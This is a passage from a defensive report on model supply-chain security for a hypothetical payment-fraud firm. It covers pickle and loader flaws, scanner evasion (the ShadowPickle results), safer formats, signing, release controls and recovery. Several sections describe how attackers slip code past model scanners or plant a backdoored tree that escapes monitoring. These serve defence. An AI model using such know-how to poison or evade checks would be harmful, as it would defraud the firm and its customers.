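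The invented firm can prevent this for its base model by setting the environment variable TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD to 1 on every machine that loads PyTorch files. This overrides the setting in any program or library. Another variable turns the protection off wherever a program has not set it explicitly, so the firm should also check that nobody has left that variable on.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government-backed catalogue of flaws, PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier could run an attacker's commands even with weights_only on. The flaw's severity score is 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the setting as safe, so careful users who turned it on by hand were exposed too.

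Version 2.6.0 fixed that flaw, but the same researcher, Ji'an Zhou, later found another. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how a malformed file could corrupt memory and possibly run code, because the loader did not properly check the file's instructions or the stated size of its data. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0, so versions from 2.6 until then have the safer default but are still vulnerable to the later flaw.

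Software suppliers may be slower to update. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed PyTorch packages, including version 2.6.0, as vulnerable in two releases of the operating system. The invented firm should check the version installed on each machine instead of assuming that the default protects it. Even the documentation for version 2.13 warns that weights_only cannot stop a file from exhausting a machine's resources and may not prevent memory corruption.

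The setting applies only to files that PyTorch loads, so it does nothing for boosted trees saved with joblib.

### Fickling and its two kinds of check

Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, can check pickle files and translate them into readable Python without running them, so an investigator can see what they would do. It can also intercept a program's calls to pickle and block any import that isn't on an allowlist.

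Trail of Bits built the allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. A permitted import must not be able to run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects, or start another deserialisation. In the company's own test, the allowlist blocked every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into ordinary models, so they may not represent everything an attacker would try.

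A fraud pipeline would probably need additions to the list of allowed imports. The invented firm's own encoder classes do not appear in public models, so Fickling would block them until somebody approved them. PyPI's *Fickling* page (version 0.1.13, November 2026) warns users to make sure any import they add cannot run an attacker's code. The firm would also have to test that the protection covers joblib, which has its own loading function.

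The same page also describes a general safety check, which is separate from the allowlist but easy to confuse with it. In February 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23875 · Pypi · Fickling* (2026) reported that this check passed files that could open network connections or change other files. Fickling's developers responded by adding more modules to a blocklist. A firm that wants an allowlist must therefore turn it on specifically.

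Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* advises people to stop using pickle altogether and says that restricted loaders are "not a foolproof solution".

### How PickleBall makes a list for each library

A general allowlist will be too short for some models and longer than necessary for others. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, reads each machine-learning library's source code and makes a separate allowlist for that library.

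PickleBall starts with the class of model that the user expects to load. If the class has a special function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall adds that function to the list of items a file may use and examines the types of data the function needs. Otherwise, it adds the class itself and examines the types of its parts. It repeats this for each new class it finds. PickleBall keeps separate records of the items a file may import and those it may call, because loading a model often requires a class but not a call to an arbitrary function.

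PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle module at loading time and enforces the list. If a file refers to something that is not on the list, PickleBall inserts a harmless placeholder and continues loading. It raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. This allows a model to load when the missing part is only a leftover training record that it never uses.

PickleBall rejected all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, or 79.8%. PyTorch's weights_only setting also rejected every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones. PickleBall increased loading time by a median of about 1.75% and took at most 30 seconds to prepare a list for a library.

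The share of models that loaded varied widely between libraries. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, but only 15 of 51 from the latest version of YOLO, an image recognition tool. Its lists of permitted imports were also much longer than necessary. The list for sentence_transformers had 1,087 imports, although the test files used five. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm, though they knew of no such attack.

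PickleBall's evaluation covered 16 libraries, which mostly handled text, speech and images, and none built boosted trees. Its analysis also cannot examine the code of classes written in C, a language that numerical packages often use for speed. PickleBall is therefore promising for fraud teams but still untested for their use.

### When a trusted name leads to different code

Most of these defences check names against a list, so they work only if each approved name still refers to the code its approver had in mind.

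*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) exploits this weakness. In its most successful attack, the model file refers only to trusted names, but the victim has also installed a package that changes the code behind one of them. The other two attacks rely on a package or an extra code file that the scanner does not recognise as dangerous. All three require the victim to accept something besides the model.

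The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 models from Hugging Face and tested the resulting 3,000 files with five open-source tools. They also tested 3,000 harmless models.

| Tool | Package attack: flagged of 1,000 | Extra-file attack: flagged of 1,000 | Changed-code attack: flagged of 1,000 | Harmless models: flagged of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
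| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| weights_only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The changed-code attack went undetected in 3,140 of 5,000 tests, which gives the paper's headline evasion rate of 63%. This rate is an average over five very different tools, so it does not predict how often the attack would succeed against a particular firm. The attack would get past PickleScan every time, but would get past ModelTracer less than one time in five.

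Pradhan and colleagues also claim to have evaded ten scanners and four model-sharing sites, which overstates the result. Fickling flagged every malicious file, but also 94% of harmless ones. They tested five of the ten scanners, all on Hugging Face, with only a few sample uploads. The changed-code samples got past all five, but Hugging Face's version of PickleScan marked the ordinary samples of the other two attacks as suspicious. Of the other three sites, OpenCSG did not scan the files, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models.

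Fickling's poor result seems to contradict Trail of Bits' claim that the tool passes 99% of safe files. The results probably differ because Pradhan and colleagues used Fickling's general safety check, while Trail of Bits tested the tool's allowlist for machine-learning models.

Results for the other tools also depended on which files were tested. ModelTracer caught 89% of malicious files in this test but only 52% in the test by Kellas and colleagues. The weights_only setting rejected 1.8% of harmless models in this test and 38% in theirs, probably because they chose libraries that add their own classes. The invented firm should test any scanner on its own past models before relying on published error rates.

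The internal store of fixed package versions would help here, because an attacker could not change trusted code just by adding a line to a downloaded model's installation instructions. Pradhan and colleagues also improved weights_only and Fickling by making them check the Python installation for tampering. The firm should run such a check before loading the model, since code that has already run could falsify the result.

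### What safer formats can store

If a format stores only data, nobody has to decide which functions are safe. Hugging Face introduced safetensors in 2022 to store the numbers in neural networks, and SecurityBrief US reports that the format is now a project of the PyTorch Foundation. Boosted-tree libraries have their own formats, and ONNX can move many kinds of model between programs.

| Format | What it can hold | What the firm must keep elsewhere | Known flaws or weak points in loading |
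|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Named arrays of numbers and short text notes | The network's code and all preprocessing | An audit found files that were also valid in another format; the developers have fixed this |
| ONNX | A graph of standard operations, including trees, scalers and common encoders | Custom Python steps, unless someone rewrites them as standard operations | Up to version 1.15.0, a model could refer to files outside its own folder (CVE-2024-27318) |
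| XGBoost JSON, or its binary equivalent, UBJSON | Trees, starting value and feature names | Imputers, encoders and custom training functions | Compiled code reads the file, so a malformed one might crash it or corrupt memory |
| LightGBM text | Trees, feature names and training settings | Imputers, separate encoders and custom training functions | The same general risk as XGBoost |
| skops | Most scikit-learn pipelines, including custom classes | The code of the custom classes | Flaws before version 0.12.0 could let unapproved code run; one helper function remained unsafe until 0.13.0 |

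The formats offer different levels of protection. A safetensors file holds numbers and labels, so loading it takes little processing. An ONNX file describes calculations. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack using ONNX, but note that attackers could abuse some of its operations in certain settings. A skops file names the Python types it needs and the user approves any unfamiliar ones, which makes skops closer to a restricted loader than to a data-only format.

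Trail of Bits audited safetensors and found a way to make polyglots, files that two programs can each read as a different format. A scanner might read such a file as a harmless model while the scoring service loads a backdoored one. To avoid this, the firm should use the same strict format for testing and live scoring and not let programs guess a file's format.

Many repositories still offer pickle files alongside safer ones. When Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face in March 2025, about 45% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model, and 21% offered no other format. If a base model comes in both pickle and safetensors formats, the invented firm should download only the safetensors file, so that no program can load the pickle version by mistake.

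### How Keras's safe mode failed

Keras, the neural-network library with the risky Lambda layers, shows how loading a file can still run code even when its format appears to hold only data. Its newer model files contain a plain-text JSON configuration that describes the network's layers, which Keras reads to rebuild them. Safe mode was supposed to stop this process from running an attacker's code.

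The flaw CVE-2025-1550 became public in March 2025. An attacker could edit the configuration to name Python functions outside Keras, and Keras would call them even in safe mode. Version 3.9.0 restricted this. Researchers then found another way around safe mode, CVE-2025-8747, which affected versions up to 3.10.0. In a third flaw, CVE-2025-9905, Keras ignored the safe mode setting without a warning when loading an older file format. Version 3.11.3 fixed this.

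JSON cannot run code, so the danger came from a loader that looked up functions by name and called them, much as pickle does. One of the skops flaws resembled the problem with older Keras files, because a helper function could load a model with joblib when the file was not in the skops format. A firm should therefore check what a loader does with the names in a file and whether it will accept an older format.

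These fixes also go out of date as researchers find new flaws. The invented firm should check the security notices for its chosen library before each monthly release and record the version it checked.

### Moving the invented firm's model out of joblib

The hypothetical firm saves its whole fraud pipeline in one joblib file. XGBoost can export the trees to JSON with a single command, but the steps that prepare payments for them take more work to export.

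| Part of the joblib file | New location | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees and the starting value, b | XGBoost JSON | Save them with XGBoost's own function |
| Imputer, with its median device age of 200 days | JSON table | Copy the medians and write a short function to fill gaps |
| Standard encoder for payment type | JSON list | Copy the categories in their exact order and rewrite the lookup |
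| Custom merchant encoder | JSON table and reviewed code | Copy the values and rebuild the rules |
| Custom feature calculations | Internal Python package | Rewrite them as ordinary functions with tests |
| Parameters of the downloaded base model | safetensors | Save the parameters and keep the network's code in the internal package |

The merchant encoder is the hardest part. Suppose it replaces each merchant type with its past fraud rate, such as 0.004 for electronics shops. For a type it has never seen, it uses the overall rate of 0.001. That rule exists only in the Python code, so a programmer who copied the table of values could easily miss it. If the new version used 0 instead, every new merchant type would look safer than it should.

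The firm could avoid some rewriting with skops, which can keep the pipeline in one file. Staff would have to approve the custom classes and protect the code that defines them, and the scoring service would still depend on a more complicated loader. ONNX is a better choice if the scoring service does not use Python. Its tools can convert the standard steps, but a programmer would have to rewrite the merchant encoder as a series of standard operations.

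JSON and a small amount of reviewed code are probably the best option for this firm, because it has few custom steps and already uses Python. The firm could write the preparation code once and use it in both training and live scoring. Each monthly release would then change only the numbers in the JSON files, so any change to the code would stand out.

Converting a pickle file to a safer format usually means loading it, which could run hidden code. Attackers can also target conversion services. In February 2024, The Hacker News reported that HiddenLayer researchers had found a way to compromise a service that converted Hugging Face models to safetensors. An attacker could have hijacked models that other people submitted and proposed changes to repositories under the service's name.

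The invented firm trains a new main model every month, so it can avoid converting that one. At the end of the next training run, the job can write the new files directly while the pipeline is still in memory. The firm must still convert the older model it keeps for comparison. It should do this on an isolated machine like the one for outside files, copy out only the numbers, and then erase the machine.

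### Checking that the scores match

Before the training job ends, it can also score a set of test payments with the original pipeline and save the results as plain numbers. A separate machine then scores the same payments with the new files, and nobody has to load a joblib file to compare the two sets of scores.

The firm could use a random sample of 330,000 payments, roughly one day's volume. It should add all 10,000 known frauds and some edge cases, such as a missing device age, a new merchant type and an amount of zero. Both versions must start from the raw payments, because the preparation steps are the most likely to have changed.

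Staff should compare the prepared features first. If two columns are swapped, the trees may still produce believable scores, and finding the cause from the scores alone would take much longer. Staff should then compare the log-odds, where a difference of 0.0001 would change a score near 0.9 by only about 0.00001. The firm could accept log-odds differences below 0.0001 and investigate every larger one.

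Rounding can cause surprisingly large differences in scores. XGBoost stores the dividing points in its trees as 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, so 0.1 becomes roughly 0.1000000015. Suppose a tree sends a payment left if a feature is below 0.1 and right otherwise, and a payment has a value of exactly 0.1. XGBoost rounds the payment's value in the same way, so the two are equal and the payment goes right. If the firm's own scoring code or a converter kept the payment's value at higher precision, 0.1 would be slightly below the stored dividing point, and the payment would go left, to a different leaf.

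A different leaf might reduce a payment's log-odds from 2.3 to 2.1. The payment's score would fall from 0.909 to 0.891, and the firm would no longer block it. If this happened to 12 of the 330,000 payments, the average difference in log-odds would be about 0.000007. The firm should look at the largest differences and at every changed decision, because an average would hide them.

If the two versions agreed on all 330,000 random payments, the firm could be 95% confident that they disagreed on fewer than about 91 of the 10 million payments each month. To reduce that uncertainty, it could run both versions on live payments for another month, with only the old version making decisions. The old version should run from the pipeline that the firm has just trained, on a machine that cannot reach other systems.

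The move to a safer format is complete only when the scoring service can no longer load the old one. Otherwise, an attacker with access to storage could put a joblib file where the service expects a model. The firm should remove every call to joblib and pickle from the service's own code. The new version also consists of several files instead of one, so the firm has to approve and sign them as a set. Without that, an attacker could replace just the merchant table, or staff could accidentally combine this month's trees with last month's medians.

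### A clean file can hold a backdoored model

None of these defences checks whether an attacker has changed the model's decisions. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered parameters from the attacks PickleBall covers. The extra tree from the earlier example, which subtracts 4 from the log-odds of any payment with the trigger, is valid XGBoost JSON. A scanner would find no forbidden function, and the trees would load without running hidden code. An ONNX file can also carry a backdoor in its graph of operations, as HiddenLayer's ShadowLogic demonstrates.

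Comparing the scores would not find a backdoor added before the move, because the old and new versions would both contain it. JSON does make the earlier check of leaf values easier, since a few lines of code can list them all.

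## Signing, release control and recovery

Once the invented firm stops using joblib, its model consists of JSON files, a safetensors file and some reviewed code. The scoring service needs to check that the training job wrote these files and that staff approved them as a set. Hashes and signatures can establish both, but they can't show that the training data was trustworthy. The firm must also control who can change the data, code and settings, and plan for an attack that succeeds anyway.

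### What hashes, signatures and provenance prove

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that an attacker cannot feasibly forge. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. If an insider lowered the model's starting value, b, from −6.9 to −7.4, the file's hash would be very different. But a hash does not show who created it, so if an attacker could replace both the model and the hash stored beside it, the two would still match. Sotiropoulos advises the fraud company to give clients the hashes of any models it shares with them. Clients should receive those hashes through a different channel from the models.

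To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but that person may have stolen the key.

Provenance is a record of which data, code and process produced the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats a signed provenance record as a claim by a named person or system. Before checking the signature, the model's recipient decides whether to trust that person or system, and can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false.

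| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches one that somebody hashed earlier | An attacker may have replaced the file and the hash |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact file | The signer may be dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
| Signed provenance | A named system states how it made the file | The system may be compromised, or the data poisoned |
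| Signed test result | A named system states how well the model did | The test may not include the attacker's trigger |

### Signing a model made of several files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. The signer lists every file's hash in a manifest and signs the manifest once. At the invented firm, the manifest would cover the trees, the medians, the merchant table and the base model's parameters, so the check would fail if an attacker replaced any of them. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model files.

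A firm can use OMS with its own keys or with Sigstore, a signing service. With Sigstore, a person or an automated job logs in, receives a certificate that lasts minutes and signs the model, so the firm has no long-lived key for a thief to copy. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, but the firm can run a private copy of the service if it wants to keep its releases out of that log.

Anyone, including an attacker, can get a valid Sigstore signature under their own name. The signature check therefore has to specify whose signature the firm expects and which login provider authenticates that identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* do.

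Some large publishers already use the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also describes the format's use on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. Both sources describe signing by publishers, but a firm that uses the models benefits only if it checks the signatures.

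The software is also young. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. In May 2026, the newest release in CERN's copy of the Python package index was still Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers label "Alpha". The invented firm could reasonably use the software, but should keep to one tested version.

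### Build records and bills of materials

OMS shows that the files have not changed since someone signed them, but it does not yet record how they were made. The Coalition for Secure AI expects signed provenance in later releases of the software. Until then, a firm can use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from source code to finished product. The current version, 1.2, has separate tracks for source code and builds.

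The first build level requires only that provenance exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the code it runs. The third level matters most for the hypothetical firm, because without it someone who altered the training code could use the key to sign false provenance.

SLSA was designed for ordinary software, where the source code largely determines the product. A fraud model also depends on its data, so the firm would have to add hashes of its payment and label files to the record. Google describes adapting SLSA and Sigstore to its AI systems in this way, building on about a decade of work on ordinary software.

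A machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) lists a model's components, such as its packages, datasets and base model. Sotiropoulos calls ML-BOMs an emerging field and treats generating them automatically as optional. He advises the company running the fraud detection system to create its own machine-readable list and use a script to check it against the company's approved standards.

In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif argues that CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for listing a system's components, record where a model came from without cryptographic proof. A firm can sign the list, but this shows only who wrote it. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements linking the training data to each output. Signing every score would take little computing power at the invented firm, which handles about four payments a second. But code hidden in the scoring service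 could also sign false scores.

Even an unsigned list is useful after an attack. If someone found a backdoor in the base model, the firm could search its lists for every release that used that model, including any copy a client still runs. Without the lists, staff would have to reconstruct old training jobs from memory and logs.

### One model from training to live service

Suppose the firm is preparing its June release. Each system checks what it receives before using it:

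1. An export job copies the payments and labels into a read-only snapshot and signs its hash. The training job checks the signature before reading any data.
2. The training job accepts only code that a second person has reviewed. It takes packages and the base model from the internal store and compares their hashes with the approved list.
3. When training ends, the build service hashes the model files, signs the manifest and records the exact data, code and components used.
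4. The evaluation job checks the manifest before loading the model. It then runs the tests and signs the results.
5. A member of the release staff reviews the results and signs an approval of the manifest's hash. An approval of "the June model" would be too vague, because someone could later attach that name to other files.
6. Release software checks the build service's signature, the test results and the approval, then copies the files to the scoring service.
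7. Each of the 20 scoring workers checks the files again, just before loading them.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible and checking the signature as late as possible. If the firm signed the model only at publication, an insider could alter the files after training and the firm would sign the altered version. If it checked the signature only at download, someone could replace the files before the next restart.

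The last check should read each file into memory once, then hash and load that same copy. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the file between the check and the load. A base model of 93 million parameters, the size of Ant's encoder, would occupy about 370 megabytes, which a server can hash in about a second. Customers would not wait any longer because the check happens before the model scores any payments.

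The service should reject a folder that contains any file not listed in the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could leave every signed file untouched and add a second merchant table, which the service might load instead of the original.

An old model's signature also remains valid. If an accomplice marked an outdated model as approved, as in the earlier example, every signature check would succeed. The firm can prevent this by putting a release number and an expiry date in the approval. For monthly releases, an expiry period of 45 days would allow for a delay.

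The signed set should also include the threshold and the table of risky locations. Otherwise, an operator could raise the threshold to 0.95 and the model would still pass every check. Operators may need to change settings quickly during an attack, so the firm could allow emergency changes that expire after a day and immediately alert a second person.

### Valid signatures on bad models

Suppose the June data includes the 200 mislabelled frauds from the earlier example. The export job signs the snapshot, which nobody has altered. The training job runs reviewed code, and the build service records the run accurately. The model then passes a test set that has no examples of the new fraud. The model approves the group's payments even though every signature is valid and every statement is true.

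If the pipeline is compromised, a model can have a valid signature even though the signed statements about how it was produced may be false. An intruder who controlled the build service could add the tree that subtracts 4 from the log-odds, sign the result and record that it came from normal training. The signature check at the scoring service would then accept the intruder's model and reject any version changed after signing.

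The Coalition for Secure AI argues that, to hide what they did, attackers would have to compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the model and the one that issues signing certificates, but this is true only if different people control those systems. If one cloud administrator at the invented firm could change both, an intruder would need only that administrator's login. The firm should put signing in a separate account and occasionally repeat the training elsewhere to check whether it produces the same trees.

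The Coalition also greatly overstates the legal protection signing gives when it claims that signing makes model producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If the invented firm had signed a poisoned model and sold it to a client, the signature would be good evidence that the firm had supplied it.

Signatures help investigators narrow down the cause of an incident. If the live files match what the build service signed, nobody altered them in storage afterwards, so investigators can concentrate on the data, the code and the build service.

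### Matching the guide's controls to attacks

Sotiropoulos's guide recommends most of the following controls under Principles 5 to 7 of the UK code, with related entries under Principles 2 and 8. The guide lists general risks beside each provision. For separate environments, these include data leaks, tampering and unauthorised deployments. The table applies the controls to particular attacks on the invented firm and adds what each control could miss.

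| Control | What it can stop at the invented firm | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | An intruder in a notebook overwrites the live model | A harmful change that goes through a normal release |
| Anonymised or synthetic data in development | Theft of customer records from a laptop | Poisoning of the real training data |
| Role-based access | A data scientist's stolen login changes the threshold | Misuse of access that the role needs |
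| Approvals | One insider releases an altered model alone | Two people working together, or a careless approver |
| Promotion by pipeline | Someone copies a file straight to the scoring service | An attacker who controls the pipeline |
| Internal store of approved components | A training job installs a newly hijacked package | A component that was already harmful when approved |
| Alerts on changes outside the process | Someone edits a label or model file directly | A false label entered in the usual way |
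| Logs that nobody can overwrite | An intruder deletes the evidence | False entries written by a compromised system |

The entries on separate environments are hard to apply to fraud detection. The code allows private training data in the training and development environments, while Sotiropoulos advises the fraud company to use anonymised or synthetic data in development. But the team still needs real payments to test whether a model catches fraud.

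The invented firm could resolve this by splitting development in two. Data scientists would write and debug code in notebooks, using synthetic payments. The pipeline would then run the reviewed code on real payments in a closed training environment, and only the model files and summary results would leave it. Staff who needed to investigate individual frauds could do so there, without permission to copy data out.

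Anonymised data may still expose customers. Many features depend on an account's history, so the firm would have to replace each account number with the same code every time. Someone who knew a few of a customer's payments might then work out that customer's code and use it to find the rest.

Role-based access is most useful when no single role can complete an attack. Sotiropoulos gives data scientists access to training data and machine-learning engineers permission to tune models. The firm should also ensure that neither group has approval rights. Suppose it has ten data scientists and four approvers, and each account has the 0.5% yearly chance of compromise used earlier. The chance that an intruder compromises at least one data scientist's account in a given year is about 4.9%, and the chance for approvers is about 2%. If the two risks were independent, an intruder would have accounts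 in both groups in about 0.1% of years.

The two risks are unlikely to be fully independent. An approver who accepts every request also removes the benefit of requiring approval, since the intruder could submit the altered model and wait. The approver should therefore see what has changed since the last release, including the number of altered labels, new components and payments that would get a different decision.

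The firm can set alerts for any write to the model store without a corresponding pipeline run, and for any change to a confirmed fraud label without one of the case numbers that the firm already requires. Sotiropoulos recommends such alerts for training data and for a model's parameters, but an intruder who used the pipeline's own login would not trigger them. The firm could catch some of these cases by also checking that each run had an approved request.

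In his example, an undocumented component weakens the internal store. The fraud company finds a model on a public site that raises fewer false alarms than its competitors, but the model has no documentation and its developer cannot provide more details. The company records its reasons and adopts the model. Its precautions include a scan for serialisation attacks, tests against disguised payments, closer monitoring, a gradual introduction on low-risk cases and a contract with former members of the development team.

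These precautions would reveal some ordinary faults, but a backdoor could remain inactive during a trial on low-risk payments. The former team members would be useful advisers, though they also had the opportunity to plant a backdoor. Hash checks after approval would confirm that the file had not changed, but would reveal nothing more about its origins. The invented firm should reject such a model unless it can limit the model's effect on its final scores, as it could with the base model.

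### Would a 20% spike reveal an attack?

In the guide's example incident, a 20% spike in "fraud signals" leads to an investigation. The fraud team isolates recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier model. It also tells other teams and introduces stricter data checks.

This trigger could detect some attacks, such as false chargebacks that teach the model to distrust thousands of honest customers, because the number of blocked payments would rise sharply. A broken encoder or a wave of real fraud could cause the same rise, and during a wave of fraud, going back to an older model might make the losses worse. Before changing anything, the team should score the same payments with the old model. If both models flag them, the payments have probably changed. If only the new one does, the team should investigate the model.

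The 20% trigger is almost useless against a narrow backdoor. If a backdoor let through 50 of the invented firm's 10,000 monthly frauds, the count would change by at most 0.5%, and it would fall if nobody reported the 50. Chance alone would typically move the monthly count by about 100, even if frauds occurred independently at a steady rate. At £200 per fraud, the group would take £10,000 a month, and it could commit 40 times as many frauds before the count moved by 20%.

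Counting frauds over shorter periods does not solve the problem. The firm has about 333 frauds a day, so 50 extra in one day would be a rise of only 15%. Hourly counts would average about 14, and chance alone would push them at least 20% above that average in nearly a quarter of all hours.

Sotiropoulos also suggests monitoring how much each feature influences the model, since a sudden drop in location's influence might indicate tampering. This check has the same weakness. If an added tree changed the log-odds by 4 for 50 payments out of 10 million, its average effect across all the payments would be 0.00002.

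The firm should look at smaller groups of payments in which 50 frauds would stand out, such as confirmed frauds that the model scored very low, or payments that the live model and an independently trained model score very differently. The usual monthly levels in this table are invented, and the figures assume that victims eventually report all 50 frauds.

| What the firm counts | Usual monthly level | Effect of the 50 frauds |
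|---|---|---|
| All fraud | 10,000 | At most 0.5% |
| Confirmed frauds that scored below 0.2 | 300 | Up 17% once all the reports arrive |
| The same, at the type of merchant used in the attack | 2 | From 2 to 52 |
| Payments scored below 0.2 live and above 0.9 by the other model | 100 | Up 50%, on the days the payments occur |

Confirmed frauds provide the strongest evidence, but confirmation takes time. At the pace Han and colleagues measured at Ant, about 33 of the 50 labels would arrive within 30 days and 47 within 90. The firm should review low-scoring frauds every week, grouped by merchant, device and the tree leaves they reach. If the fraudsters control the accounts on both sides of the payments, there may be no reports to review.

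Comparing two models does not require labels. With 150 disagreements a month, analysts could examine all of them, and the attack would account for a third. The older model the firm keeps for comparison is useful, but it came from the same pipeline and may share a fault. A better check would be a small model that another team trains in a separate account, with its own code and without the downloaded base model.

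Both models could still learn the same mistake from the same poisoned labels, so comparing them works much better for detecting an edited file or altered training code than for detecting fraud that has always been mislabelled.

### Finding the first bad training run

Suppose by mid-June the firm has confirmed 40 frauds that share a trigger. Its investigators can score them with every model released since January, using each version's own preprocessing. The table shows the typical score under each of three possible causes, again with invented numbers.

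| Release | Someone edited the April model file | Someone changed the training code in April | Poisoned labels built up from April |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| February | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| March | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| April | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| May | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| June | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An edited model file affects only one release, unless the attacker edits the next one too, while changed code affects every model built with it until someone corrects the code. Poisoning can grow stronger because once the score falls below 0.9, the firm blocks fewer of the group's payments and so labels fewer as fraud.

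The investigators should then rerun the April training with the saved data, code and components. If the new model gives a normal score, someone probably altered the original after training or interfered with the training machine. If the new model also gives 0.18, the investigators can replace the April labels, code, packages and base model with the March versions, one at a time, until the score returns to normal.

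This gives the date of the first affected model, but the break-in may have happened earlier. An intruder could have entered in February and waited. The investigators still need the access logs, and they should check everything else the same account changed.

If the firm returned to "the previous version" in June, it would restore the May model, which is also bad in two of the three cases. The March model looks safe for this trigger, but the same intruder may have added another. The method also fails if the group's type of fraud was new, because every older model may score it low even without tampering.

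### What to keep in backups

Sotiropoulos tells the fraud company to keep backups of its latest clean dataset and model versions, but it is hard to know which ones are clean. If an attack takes three months to show up in the labels, a company that keeps only the latest copy may have saved a poisoned one.

The fictional firm should keep every month's data for at least two years, if its rules on customer data allow this. A month's 10 million payments, with 87 features per payment stored as 32-bit numbers, take up about 3.5 gigabytes, so 24 months would need only about 84 gigabytes. The firm also needs to keep the signed model from each training run, along with the code, packages, base model, settings and random numbers used.

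The label store should keep a full history of each label. If an analyst changes a payment from "fraudulent" to "legitimate", the store should add a new entry and keep the old one, with the date and source of each. If the firm discovered that an intruder had used one analyst's account since March, it could rebuild the training data without that account's decisions and have someone else review the cases.

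Backups should be kept in a separate account that training staff cannot change. Investigators should copy the affected systems before restoring anything, since restoration could destroy evidence of how the attacker got in.

### Restoring the service

The right response depends on the attack. If a model file might contain hidden code, the firm should stop the affected scoring machines immediately, because that code could be stealing passwords. If the problem is a narrow backdoor with a known trigger, replacing the whole model may do more harm than good.

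If the invented firm went back to an older model that caught four percentage points less fraud, like the fixed one in the study by Tan and colleagues, it would miss 400 more frauds a month, compared with the 50 it misses because of the backdoor. The firm could instead keep the June model for a short time, with a rule that sends every payment with the trigger to an analyst, while it trains a clean replacement. This makes sense only if investigators are confident that they have found the whole attack.

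Sotiropoulos suggests using manual backup processes until the company can restore a tested model. Analysts could not review all 330,000 payments a day. Reviewing even 50,000 a month, at five minutes each, would take about 28 full-time analysts. The hypothetical firm therefore needs hand-written rules for most payments and an older model running on separate machines, with analysts reviewing the riskiest cases.

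Before retraining, the firm must remove the attacker's access and replace the passwords, tokens and signing keys the attacker could have reached. It should also build a new training machine instead of cleaning the old one. Otherwise, the attacker could alter the new model too. The new model should then go through every normal check, including tests on the 40 confirmed frauds and on similar payments without the trigger.

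The guide also advises companies to give customers at least a month's notice of model updates. A firm that sells its fraud service should agree an exception for emergencies with customers in advance. Its recovery plan should cover every copy of the model, including older versions. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, the fraud company still runs an old version for one group of customers on software that it cannot upgrade.

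Finally, the firm has to withdraw its approval of every affected version. Deleting the files instead would destroy evidence, and their signatures would still be valid on any copy. If the April model stayed approved, someone with access to the registry could redeploy it with its backdoor.

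## What security codes and financial rules require

Most of the controls in the invented firm's release process are good practice rather than legal requirements. The UK government and ETSI (the European Telecommunications Standards Institute) have written detailed requirements for AI security, but they are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, though it sets few requirements for a model that only detects payment fraud. DORA, the EU regulation on financial firms' digital resilience, sets binding general rules for payment firms' computer systems. American and British supervisors publish guidance on how banks should manage their models.

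Suppose the invented firm holds a UK licence and has a subsidiary in Ireland that uses the same model for EU customers. UK law requires the parent to manage its operational and security risks and to protect customers' data, but does not set out how to protect a model file. The subsidiary must comply with DORA.

### From the UK code to a European Standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Many of its provisions use the word "shall", which marks a requirement of the code rather than a legal obligation.

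According to the UK's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 respondents to the question supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed the plan. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding requirements immediately. The government kept the code voluntary, citing the level of support.

After the consultation, the government widened its definition of a developer to include anyone who adapts a model. The invented firm trains its downloaded base model further, so it counts as a developer of that model, and it is also a system operator because it runs the result. Companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably outside the code, so a fraud team that buys from a reseller cannot assume the seller follows it.

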